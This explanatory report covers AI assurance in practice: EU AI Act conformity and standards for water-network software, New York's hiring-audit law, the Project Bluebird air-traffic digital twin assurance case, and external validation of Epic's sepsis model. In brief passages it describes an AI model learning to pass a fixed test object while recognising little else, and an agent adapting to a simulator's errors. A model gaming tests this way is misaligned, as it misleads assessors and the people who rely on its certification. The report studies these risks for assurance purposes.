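After the sale, the vendor must collect and analyse data on how the software performs. If the software causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the vendor must report it within two days of learning about it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to software that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the vendor planned and documented them in the original assessment. The vendor could therefore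 let its pressure model learn from each season's data without repeating the assessment, provided it had set the limits of that learning beforehand.

The water company has duties as well. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, watch how the software performs and keep the logs for at least six months.

But critical infrastructure is exempt from several of the Act's other duties. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems, but not those for critical infrastructure (point 2). People have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of decisions based on these systems, and vendors register them nationally instead of in the EU database.

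These exemptions are understandable, since a pressure alarm is rarely used to make decisions about a particular person, and a public list of a water network's safety software might help an attacker. But the impact assessment would have required the water company to write down who in its town could be harmed, such as home dialysis patients, who depend on clean water more than most, and what it would do about it. The directive on critical entities also requires a risk assessment, but of the service as a whole, not specifically of the AI system.

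### Standards that stand in for the law

Articles 9 to 15 are short and general, so the Act relies on technical standards to explain how to meet them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. If a vendor follows one, authorities must assume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It also extends only as far as the standard covers the requirement, according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

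Most of the standards are not ready. The table shows their status in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Status, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Draft |
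| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |

EN 18286 became the first of these to carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard helps the vendor with Article 17, but it covers the vendor's procedures and does not specify how many dangerous pressure drops the software may miss.

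To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, and describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. A standard could therefore give vendors legal protection while known objections to it are still unanswered. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness.

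The late standards are a main reason the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they have no high-risk duties to enforce for now.

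Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a vendor that lawfully sells one pressure sensor in November 2027 may go on selling identical ones for years without a conformity assessment. This gives vendors a reason to keep an old design even when a change would make it safer.

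### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Vendors can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for "AI management systems". An AI management system is a set of arrangements within an organisation, under which it adopts a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations and issue certificates.

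An auditor might confirm that the vendor tests every release and follows up on failures without having to find out whether the software notices a pressure drop in an iron pipe in January. The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the vendor works in an orderly way, which makes good products more likely, but it doesn't establish whether any particular product is good. A water company that asks for the certificate should also ask for the test results.

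An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for EN 18286, lists ISO/IEC 42001 only as a related standard. Both standards deal with the organisation, but EN 18286 ties the vendor's procedures to the Act's requirements, while a company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives.

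### Why a list may be the better choice

The EU has good reasons to prefer a list. The Act applies the same articles to every vendor of pressure software in 27 countries, whose authorities differ greatly in size and expertise. If each authority judged safety arguments on their merits, a vendor might pass in one country and fail in another because different people read the file.

With a list, companies also know in advance what they have to do. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) includes legal certainty, which makes investment easier, among the aims of the proposed Act. If the set of harmonised standards were complete, a vendor could plan its tests and budget before writing any code.

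Enforcement is also simpler. An official who knows nothing about water pressure can establish that a product keeps no logs, and can defend that decision in court. Proving that a 500-page safety argument is unconvincing would be much harder. The penalties are large enough to matter. Most breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

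Finally, the procedure should be fairly cheap. The vendor pays no outside assessor for infrastructure software and can reuse most of one technical file for every customer, while a safety case would need new work for each town. But the saving depends on the standards. The Digital Omnibus states that compliance became a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

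This case seems strong for the parts of the Act that somebody can check, such as logs, instructions and documentation. It is weaker on whether the remaining risk is low enough, which is what a water company cares about most.

### Who decides what is "acceptable"

The Act leaves the question of acceptable risk to judgment. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's official text as amended, requires the vendor to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or specify who decides. Under internal control, the vendor will usually decide.

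Suppose the software misses one dangerous pressure drop in 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on what other alarms the network has, how much chlorine is in the water, and how quickly the company can warn people not to drink it. Article 9 requires the vendor to set its performance measures and thresholds before testing, which prevents it from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. But the thresholds only have to be "appropriate" to the intended purpose. If the vendor had set the threshold at detecting 99 per cent of dangerous drops, the software would pass with 99.5 per cent. An official who thought the threshold should have been 99.9 per cent would need to justify that with an argument about water safety.

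Articles 9 and 10 use similar words. According to CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers*, Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 9 requires vendors to remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than the British ALARP test, which takes cost into account, though the same sentence requires only "adequate" design. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* traces the Act's controls to the principles of precaution and proportionality, which could conflict in this example. Precaution favours another year of testing on iron pipes, but leaving the town without the alarm for that year might be disproportionate.

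Some vagueness is unavoidable because the same articles cover software that marks exams, sorts job applications and monitors water pipes, and no single error rate would suit all three. The coming standard on risk management may settle how a vendor should decide what is acceptable, but because it covers every high-risk use, it can hardly specify how many pressure drops the pipe-monitoring software may miss.

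Article 9 also covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information. If the water company leaves one tired employee to handle every alarm at night, the vendor can warn against this in the instructions and design for it to some extent, but cannot change the rota. The water company must provide competent oversight, but nobody has to produce a single document showing that the software, the staff and the other alarms together keep the water safe.

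### Adding an argument to the file

Some researchers want vendors to fill this gap with assurance arguments. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI safety components in industrial machinery ("homologation" means official approval of a product type). It points out that neither the AI Act nor the EU's machinery law mentions assurance arguments, but the documents both laws require already contain much of what an argument needs.

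Under the proposal, the vendor starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divides it until each part is precise enough to measure. For the pressure software, one part might be that it raises the alarm within two minutes of a dangerous drop, in every district, with at least 30 meters working. The vendor attaches evidence to each part and keeps checking it after the sale, using safety performance indicators. For example, if a system that detects people misses a person in more than a set number of successive camera frames, say five, the claim no longer holds and engineers must look for the cause. The water company could do the same by recording every low-pressure event that its staff found before the software did. These records would also support the monitoring that the Act requires after sale.

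Locherer and colleagues give another reason not to rely on a fixed list of tests. An assessor might check that a conventional sensor detects a standard black cylinder. An AI model could learn to recognise that cylinder and little else, so passing the test would prove almost nothing. They suggest that assessors could keep representative test data secret from the manufacturer.

The proposal is still untested, and the paper contains no trial showing that such an argument helps assessors make better decisions. Its authors expect small companies to struggle with the cost. The proposal also assumes that a notified body will read the argument. That was reasonable for the machinery the authors had in mind, although the Digital Omnibus has since moved the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery law. For a water network under internal control, no outsider has to read the argument. Confirmation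 bias is most harmful in this situation, because the vendor would be writing to persuade itself.

Stettinger and colleagues propose using the operational design domain throughout development to choose test scenarios, estimate the remaining risks and decide where to restrict use. For the pressure software, the vendor might find the risk acceptable in towns with plenty of meters but not in villages with three, and exclude the villages in the instructions. The judgement that a risk is "acceptable" would then be easier to check, because a reader could see which conditions it applied to. Someone would still have to justify the minimum number of meters.

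### What happened when New York required audits

The EU's high-risk rules have no track record yet, but New York City has enforced a much narrower duty since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool for race and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can report a low one and still comply.

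In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The missing audits do not show that about 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which is what the study's title refers to. The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases, but employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish.

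*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a later audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, gives some reason to suspect real breaches. The city department in charge had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. But 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

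The auditors did not prove the 17 potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. Neither study shows whether the audits made hiring fairer. Together, the studies show that a requirement anyone can check on a website may still go unchecked, and that the decision about who is covered can matter more than the requirement.

European authorities will have stronger powers than New York's, including access to technical files and far larger fines, but they will face a similar problem with scope. Under the Digital Omnibus, whether software has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the vendor determines. A vendor that describes its pressure software as an energy-saving tool may conclude that Annex III does not cover it, and then it has no high-risk file to prepare and nothing to register. To check such conclusions, an authority would have to examine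 products that nobody had declared, much as the Comptroller's auditors rechecked companies that the city had already cleared.

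## A digital twin of UK airspace: an assurance case step by step

Under the AI Act, a vendor can complete the whole procedure without writing an argument that its product is good enough. Researchers in British air traffic control have written such an argument and published much of it, although it concerns a simulator, not the AI that might one day direct aircraft.

The simulator belongs to Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the company that controls most UK airspace), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, the partners want to develop competent "AI agents", programs that choose instructions for aircraft and might eventually advise human controllers. Controllers already have tools that predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts. But *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and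 colleagues, 2026) notes that no system in operation suggests how to resolve them.

Nobody would let an untested agent direct real aircraft, so the agents practise in a digital twin, a simulation that draws on data from the system it represents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which uses NATS's records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A researcher picks a sector, a block of airspace that one controller normally directs. Aircraft elsewhere retrace their recorded paths. When an aircraft enters the chosen sector, the twin starts simulating its flight, and the agent can tell the aircraft to climb, descend, turn or change speed. The twin can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, which lets an agent build up thousands of hours of practice.

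### How a simulator's errors spread

Suppose an agent directs traffic in the twin for 1,000 hours and always keeps aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, the usual minimum in this airspace. If the simulated aircraft descend more predictably than real ones, the agent had an easier job than a human controller, and you could not tell this from its score. Another 1,000 hours would not help, because they would contain the same error. Training the agent in the twin makes the problem worse, because it may have adapted to the twin's mistakes.

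A test environment can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS describes an agent that had to run in real time so an instructor could watch. The team limited how far ahead the agent could plan, and it then failed an exam partly because of poor long-term planning. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method.

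Other tools can inherit the twin's errors. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) uses the twin's predicted climbs and descents to help work out which aircraft a controller has to consider together. A bad prediction could leave an aircraft out of that group.

### The goal claim and its context

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) therefore built an assurance case for the twin itself. Their goal claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The claim covers the twin's simulation of real airspace and of Basic Training, the five-month course for new NATS trainees.

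They used Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method with a free online tool for building assurance cases. It is based on GSN, and its term for the claims beneath the goal is "property claims". *Ethical Assurance* (2021) had already used GSN's elements for ethical claims, and *Fair by design* (2024) applied TEA to fairness. TEA's developers want people who have never written a safety case to be able to take part, and to argue for properties other than safety. The team is also meant to attach assumptions and justifications to its evidence, so a reader can see why the team chose a particular measure.

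Six items of context define the terms in the goal claim:

- En route UK airspace (C1): the area that the London Area Control Centre manages, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. The case covers civil aircraft only.
- Basic Training (C2): the training college's fictional sector, Medway, its exercises and its flight simulator, plus some simpler practice sectors.
- Digital twin (C3): the software, the data that feed it and the methods it uses to predict flight paths.
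- Sufficient fidelity (C4): how realistically the twin represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing, too coarse or physically implausible.
- Sufficient accuracy (C5): how closely the twin's output matches the true data, on a suitable measure and within a suitable threshold.
- Intended uses (C6): training and testing AI agents by simulating what would happen if they gave particular instructions.

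C4 and C5 describe what kind of evidence would count but give no numbers. The team has to decide what is "sufficient" separately for each lower-level claim.

C6 also limits where the case applies. NATS (2026) announced that it had used the twin in autumn 2025 to assess people applying to become controllers. That may be a good use, but evidence that the twin suits AI agents does not establish that it helps NATS pick the right recruits. NATS expects to know more once the first group has finished training and started work.

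### Four strategies in a chain

The team divided the argument into four strategies, each with its own standard of comparison.

| Strategy | What the team examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline (S1) | The cleaned flight, radar and weather records | The real world |
| Virtual environment (S2) | The twin's replay of those records | The cleaned records |
| Trajectory predictor (S3) | The twin's simulated flight paths | The replay |
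| AI agents (S4) | The agents' connection to the twin, their performance and their explanations | Performance measures and expert judgement |

This arrangement helps engineers locate a fault. If a simulated aircraft turns up in the wrong place, they can check whether the replay was right before attributing the error to the predictor. But each comparison can be no more reliable than the ones above it in the table.

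For example, when a controller tells a pilot to "descend when ready", NATS's system records "descend now" by default. In S1, the team looks for this common error by using radar data to measure how long the aircraft waited, then corrects the label. If the team missed one, the check in S2 would find nothing wrong, because the replay and the cleaned record contain the same false instruction. In S3, the simulated aircraft would descend at once while the replayed one stayed level, so the predictor would appear to be at fault. In S4, an aircraft might enter the agent's sector already descending, and the agent would have to resolve a conflict that never existed.

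S2 can introduce errors of its own. The twin works in steps of six seconds and takes the wind at any point from the nearest value in its weather data. Human controllers have caught some larger mistakes by eye. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta quote a NATS engineer who described controllers objecting that an aircraft would not have entered where it did, or that a sector was the wrong shape.

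For S4, the team plans to count how often aircraft come too close and to measure fuel use, compliance with agreements between sectors and other aspects of performance. The agents also sit a version of the trainees' exams, graded by human instructors, which can reveal safety problems that the counts miss. Instructors found that Hawk, a rules-based agent, kept aircraft far enough apart throughout but gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to *ensure* separation. To ensure separation, trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. By August 2025, Hawk was satisfactory in planning, coordination and controlling technique, but still unsatisfactory in safety.

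Instructors' grades also need checking. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is much better than chance, but instructors could still disagree about a borderline agent. They were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

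### One branch in full: a Boeing 737 descending

Under S3, the team has to show that the twin reproduces the uncertainty in real flight paths. The team divides this claim by phase of flight and then by type of aircraft. The published example is the Boeing 737-800 in descent, because the 737-800 is the most common aircraft in the airspace and descent is the hardest phase to model.

The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), calculates how fast an aircraft gains or loses height. Without its correction for air temperature, the equation is:

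rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × energy share

The energy share is the fraction of energy used to change height rather than speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the rate of climb is negative. BADA predicts one path for each aircraft type from a given starting point. But real 737s differ in weight, airline procedures and pilot response time, and controllers usually don't know these details.

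The team kept BADA's equation but replaced its fixed values for drag and airspeed with values learned from real flights. At height h, drag becomes:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average drag at that height, each φ is a typical pattern of deviation from the average, and each α measures how strongly a particular flight shows that pattern. Airspeed has the same form. For each simulated descent, the twin draws a set of α values at random from a distribution fitted to past flights, then solves BADA's equation. Different draws can produce steeper or shallower descents, but the equation keeps them physically plausible.

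The property claim (P8.1.1) is that these simulated descents vary in the same way as real ones. To support it, the team used two measures to compare simulated flights with real flights held back from training. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far, on average, the simulated values would have to shift to match the real distribution.

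| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to reach the bottom | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

In the last row, the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending differed from the real share by up to about 16 percentage points. The simulated times would have to move by about 32 seconds on average to match the real ones.

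Keane and colleagues attach three assumptions to the evidence on airspeed, each with a justification:

- Airspeed is a relevant quantity, because the model learns it directly and it indicates how far the aircraft has travelled.
- The two measures are appropriate, because the KS distance finds the largest mismatch, while the Wasserstein distance is in familiar units and more sensitive to extreme cases.
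- There is no fixed threshold for failure, because BADA's single path cannot serve as a benchmark for a distribution, and a reasonable limit would depend on the aircraft and the data available.

Under the third assumption, the branch has no pass mark. For now, the team judges whether the distributions look similar and whether each version of the model improves on the last. A reader can check the figure of 31.8 seconds but cannot tell whether it is "sufficient". Pepper and colleagues note that a regulator could set limits later. The team might also find a limit by shifting the simulated descent times by 30 seconds, running the agents again and seeing whether their results change. If the results don't change, an error of that size probably doesn't matter for this use.

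The training college took a similar approach to its own exercises, and its instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the minimum separation, were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The average error in all 31 practice exercises was well below both limits. But in one of the three exams used to grade the agents, 7.9 per cent of aircraft exceeded a limit even though the mean horizontal error was only 0.17 nautical miles. The team checked these aircraft by hand to confirm that the errors had not created or removed a conflict. This is good evidence about the exams, but the college's simulator lacks the uncertainty of real flights, so a high grade would not show that an agent could cope with it.

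The predictor can also produce a single most likely path, which should at least be more accurate than BADA's. For descending 737s in one week of July 2019, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and the error in airspeed was 27 per cent lower. This is a clear improvement, but if the predicted rate were wrong by 566 feet per minute for two minutes, the predicted height would be off by more than 1,100 feet. The week also falls within the three months of 2019 that supplied the training data, so the result is weak evidence of the predictor's accuracy in winter or on 2026 traffic.

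The team plans to test the predictor by having the twin give a range for each flight's future position or speed. The true value should fall within that range 95 per cent of the time. The team also intends to limit the width of the ranges, because a predictor could otherwise pass by making them very wide.

The strictest threshold in the case applies to practice scenarios that a language model writes. The team asks GPT-5 for a scenario with, for example, eight aircraft and no conflicts among them, then checks the result automatically. The team requires a perfect score on tests with 2 to 30 aircraft, averaged over 10 invented sectors, and GPT-5 achieves this after feedback on its mistakes. But these tests show only that GPT-5 follows instructions, and the team still needs evidence that its scenarios resemble real traffic. Each language model also needs its own claim, so the team must repeat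 the tests if it changes to a newer one.

### How the team used EASA's guidance

The UN's regulation on automated driving covers the simulations that manufacturers use, but air traffic control has no comprehensive rules for assuring a digital twin. Keane and colleagues therefore drew on machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They expect guidance from Britain's own regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, to be similar.

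The team used EASA's objectives for developers, and its suggested ways of meeting them, to decide what to claim and what evidence to collect. For example, EASA wants the training data to be complete. For the twin, this means having both the radar track and the controller's instructions for each flight, with no long gaps. EASA also asks for a measure of the uncertainty in a model's output, which led to the claim about varying descents.

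The guidance also affected the order of the checks. Software engineers often describe their work as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adapted this into a W for machine learning, adding steps to prepare data, train a model and check what it has learned before testing it again in the finished software. The comparison of 737 descents is part of the check on the trained model, and the planned 95 per cent test is part of the check on the finished software.

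The team chose which objectives applied, and some parts of the twin fall outside the guidance. EASA's paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). Keane and colleagues place their agents between Level 2 and Level 3 (more advanced automation). EASA's paper also doesn't cover scenarios generated by a language model, so the team had to assume that somebody else had adequately documented and verified GPT-5's training. That is a large assumption about a commercial model, but it matters less here because the team can check each scenario.

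EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

### What the case leaves out

Keane and colleagues describe the assurance case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. The case covers only accuracy and fidelity, and they leave safety, security and ethics for a larger one.

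The twin represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form. It does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or conditional instructions, such as slowing down 12 miles before a certain point. It also treats "this speed or greater" as "exactly this speed", so a simulated pilot never flies faster and catches up with the aircraft in front, as a real pilot might.

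Emergencies are another gap. Researchers have to set up radio failures and sudden losses of cabin pressure by hand, so an agent could practise for thousands of hours without encountering one. Aircraft that are retracing recorded paths also can't react to anything the agent does.

All seven authors work for organisations that built the twin, so confirmation bias is a concern, although they have been unusually open about what is missing. They planned a workshop with regulators and outside experts for March 2026. The partners have also released part of the software as Project Bluebird's *bluebird_dt*, which lets outsiders look for faults in the code. But Pepper and colleagues had said the public version would exclude proprietary components, so outsiders will probably find it much harder to check the data pipeline, on which everything else depends.

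### What operational use would need

Before an agent could advise controllers about real traffic, NATS would need a safety case. Keane and colleagues suggest that the team would have to search for ways the system could fail, set stricter thresholds and look beyond average errors, for instance by finding the level that 99.9 per cent of prediction errors stay below. The present case could become one part of that safety case.

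The team may not be able to assure the twin and the agent separately. Keane and colleagues assume for now that it can, but warn that the two might behave in unexpected ways together. For example, an agent might use the twin's predictions to choose an instruction that takes an aircraft into conditions where those predictions are poor. Continuously updating the predictor from live data would create another difficulty, because current certification processes do not allow a system to keep learning while in use.

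The twin could warn an agent when traffic or weather goes outside the range its data cover, and the agent could then hand control back. A person would then have to take over, probably in unusual conditions and after a period of watching instead of controlling. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms for *Trust & Air Traffic Control*. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues when a tool is likely to be wrong, and their training tells them never to rely on tools alone. They must also control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification. If an agent did most of the controlling, they could lose some of the skill they would need to correct it. An operational safety case would therefore need evidence about controllers working with the agent over months, which the twin could help collect because it allows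 people and agents to control neighbouring sectors.

Project Bluebird also planned a "shadow" trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive live flight data and direct simulated copies of the aircraft while human controllers directed the real ones. This would test the twin on current traffic at no risk to passengers. But once the agent gave an instruction that the controller had not, the real aircraft would no longer show whether the simulated one was behaving correctly.

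## A sepsis alert in hospitals: from model accuracy to patient safety

Hospitals can also run an AI system in shadow, recording what it would have told staff while they treat patients as usual. Yet hundreds of American hospitals were already using one sepsis alert when the first independent test of it came out. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until later, so an early warning could save lives.

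The alert comes from the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells patient record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a risk score for each patient from data already in the record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set, a message prompts staff to check the patient.

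A hospital would want to claim that the alert gets patients with sepsis treated sooner, and that its false alarms do not harm anyone else. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the narrower claim that the model gives higher scores to patients who go on to develop sepsis.

### The first version and the Michigan test

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, after developing and validating it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

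In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The table combines their results with the figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

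| Measure | Meaning | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of stays without sepsis that it left unflagged | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged stays in which sepsis occurred | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged stays without sepsis | 95% |
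| Alert burden | Share of all stays with an alert | 18% |

The negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks. Because 93 per cent of all stays involved no sepsis, a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93 per cent.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so about 843 of its alerts were right. In all but 183 of those 843 cases, the patient was already getting timely antibiotics. The alert might have helped those 183 patients, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

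The gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's came mainly from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly learning to detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, according to Dutta and colleagues' summary of the 2024 study.

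Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold and that the analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The threshold objection is weak because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed cases but could not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, and Epic built tuning into the next version. Michigan was not an outlier, either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

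### The current version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also changed the outcome the model predicts to Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines signs of a suspected infection (a culture order and antibiotics) with signs of failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

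The first outside results were good. Dutta and colleagues report that Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 study of one hospital's emergency department found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original version. Three more studies followed in 2026. Wong and colleagues tested the model at four health systems that were using it. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues also ran the model silently, at three hospitals around Boston, but used Epic's general version instead of a locally trained one.

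| Study | Hospital stays or visits | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% | about 2–10 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 2 hours |

Version 2 beat the original on every measure at all four sites Wong and colleagues studied. It still did fairly well when they counted only the time before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

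These figures leave out some important cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60 per cent sensitivity applies to the other 70 per cent, so the alert caught roughly 42 per cent of all cases there.

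Once an alert is in use, it can also affect which patients meet the definition of sepsis. If a doctor responds to it by ordering a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert would count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2. The two silent studies avoid this problem, but like any study that relies on this definition, they cannot count patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

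### False alarms when sepsis is rare

A model with a high AUC can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the share of patients who have sepsis, called the prevalence, as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Wong and colleagues' figures for version 2 at Michigan are a prevalence of 4.1 per cent, a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. At those rates, about 41 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 17 per cent of the other 959, or 163 patients. Staff therefore have 188 flagged patients to assess, of whom 25 have or will get sepsis, a positive predictive value of 13 per cent.

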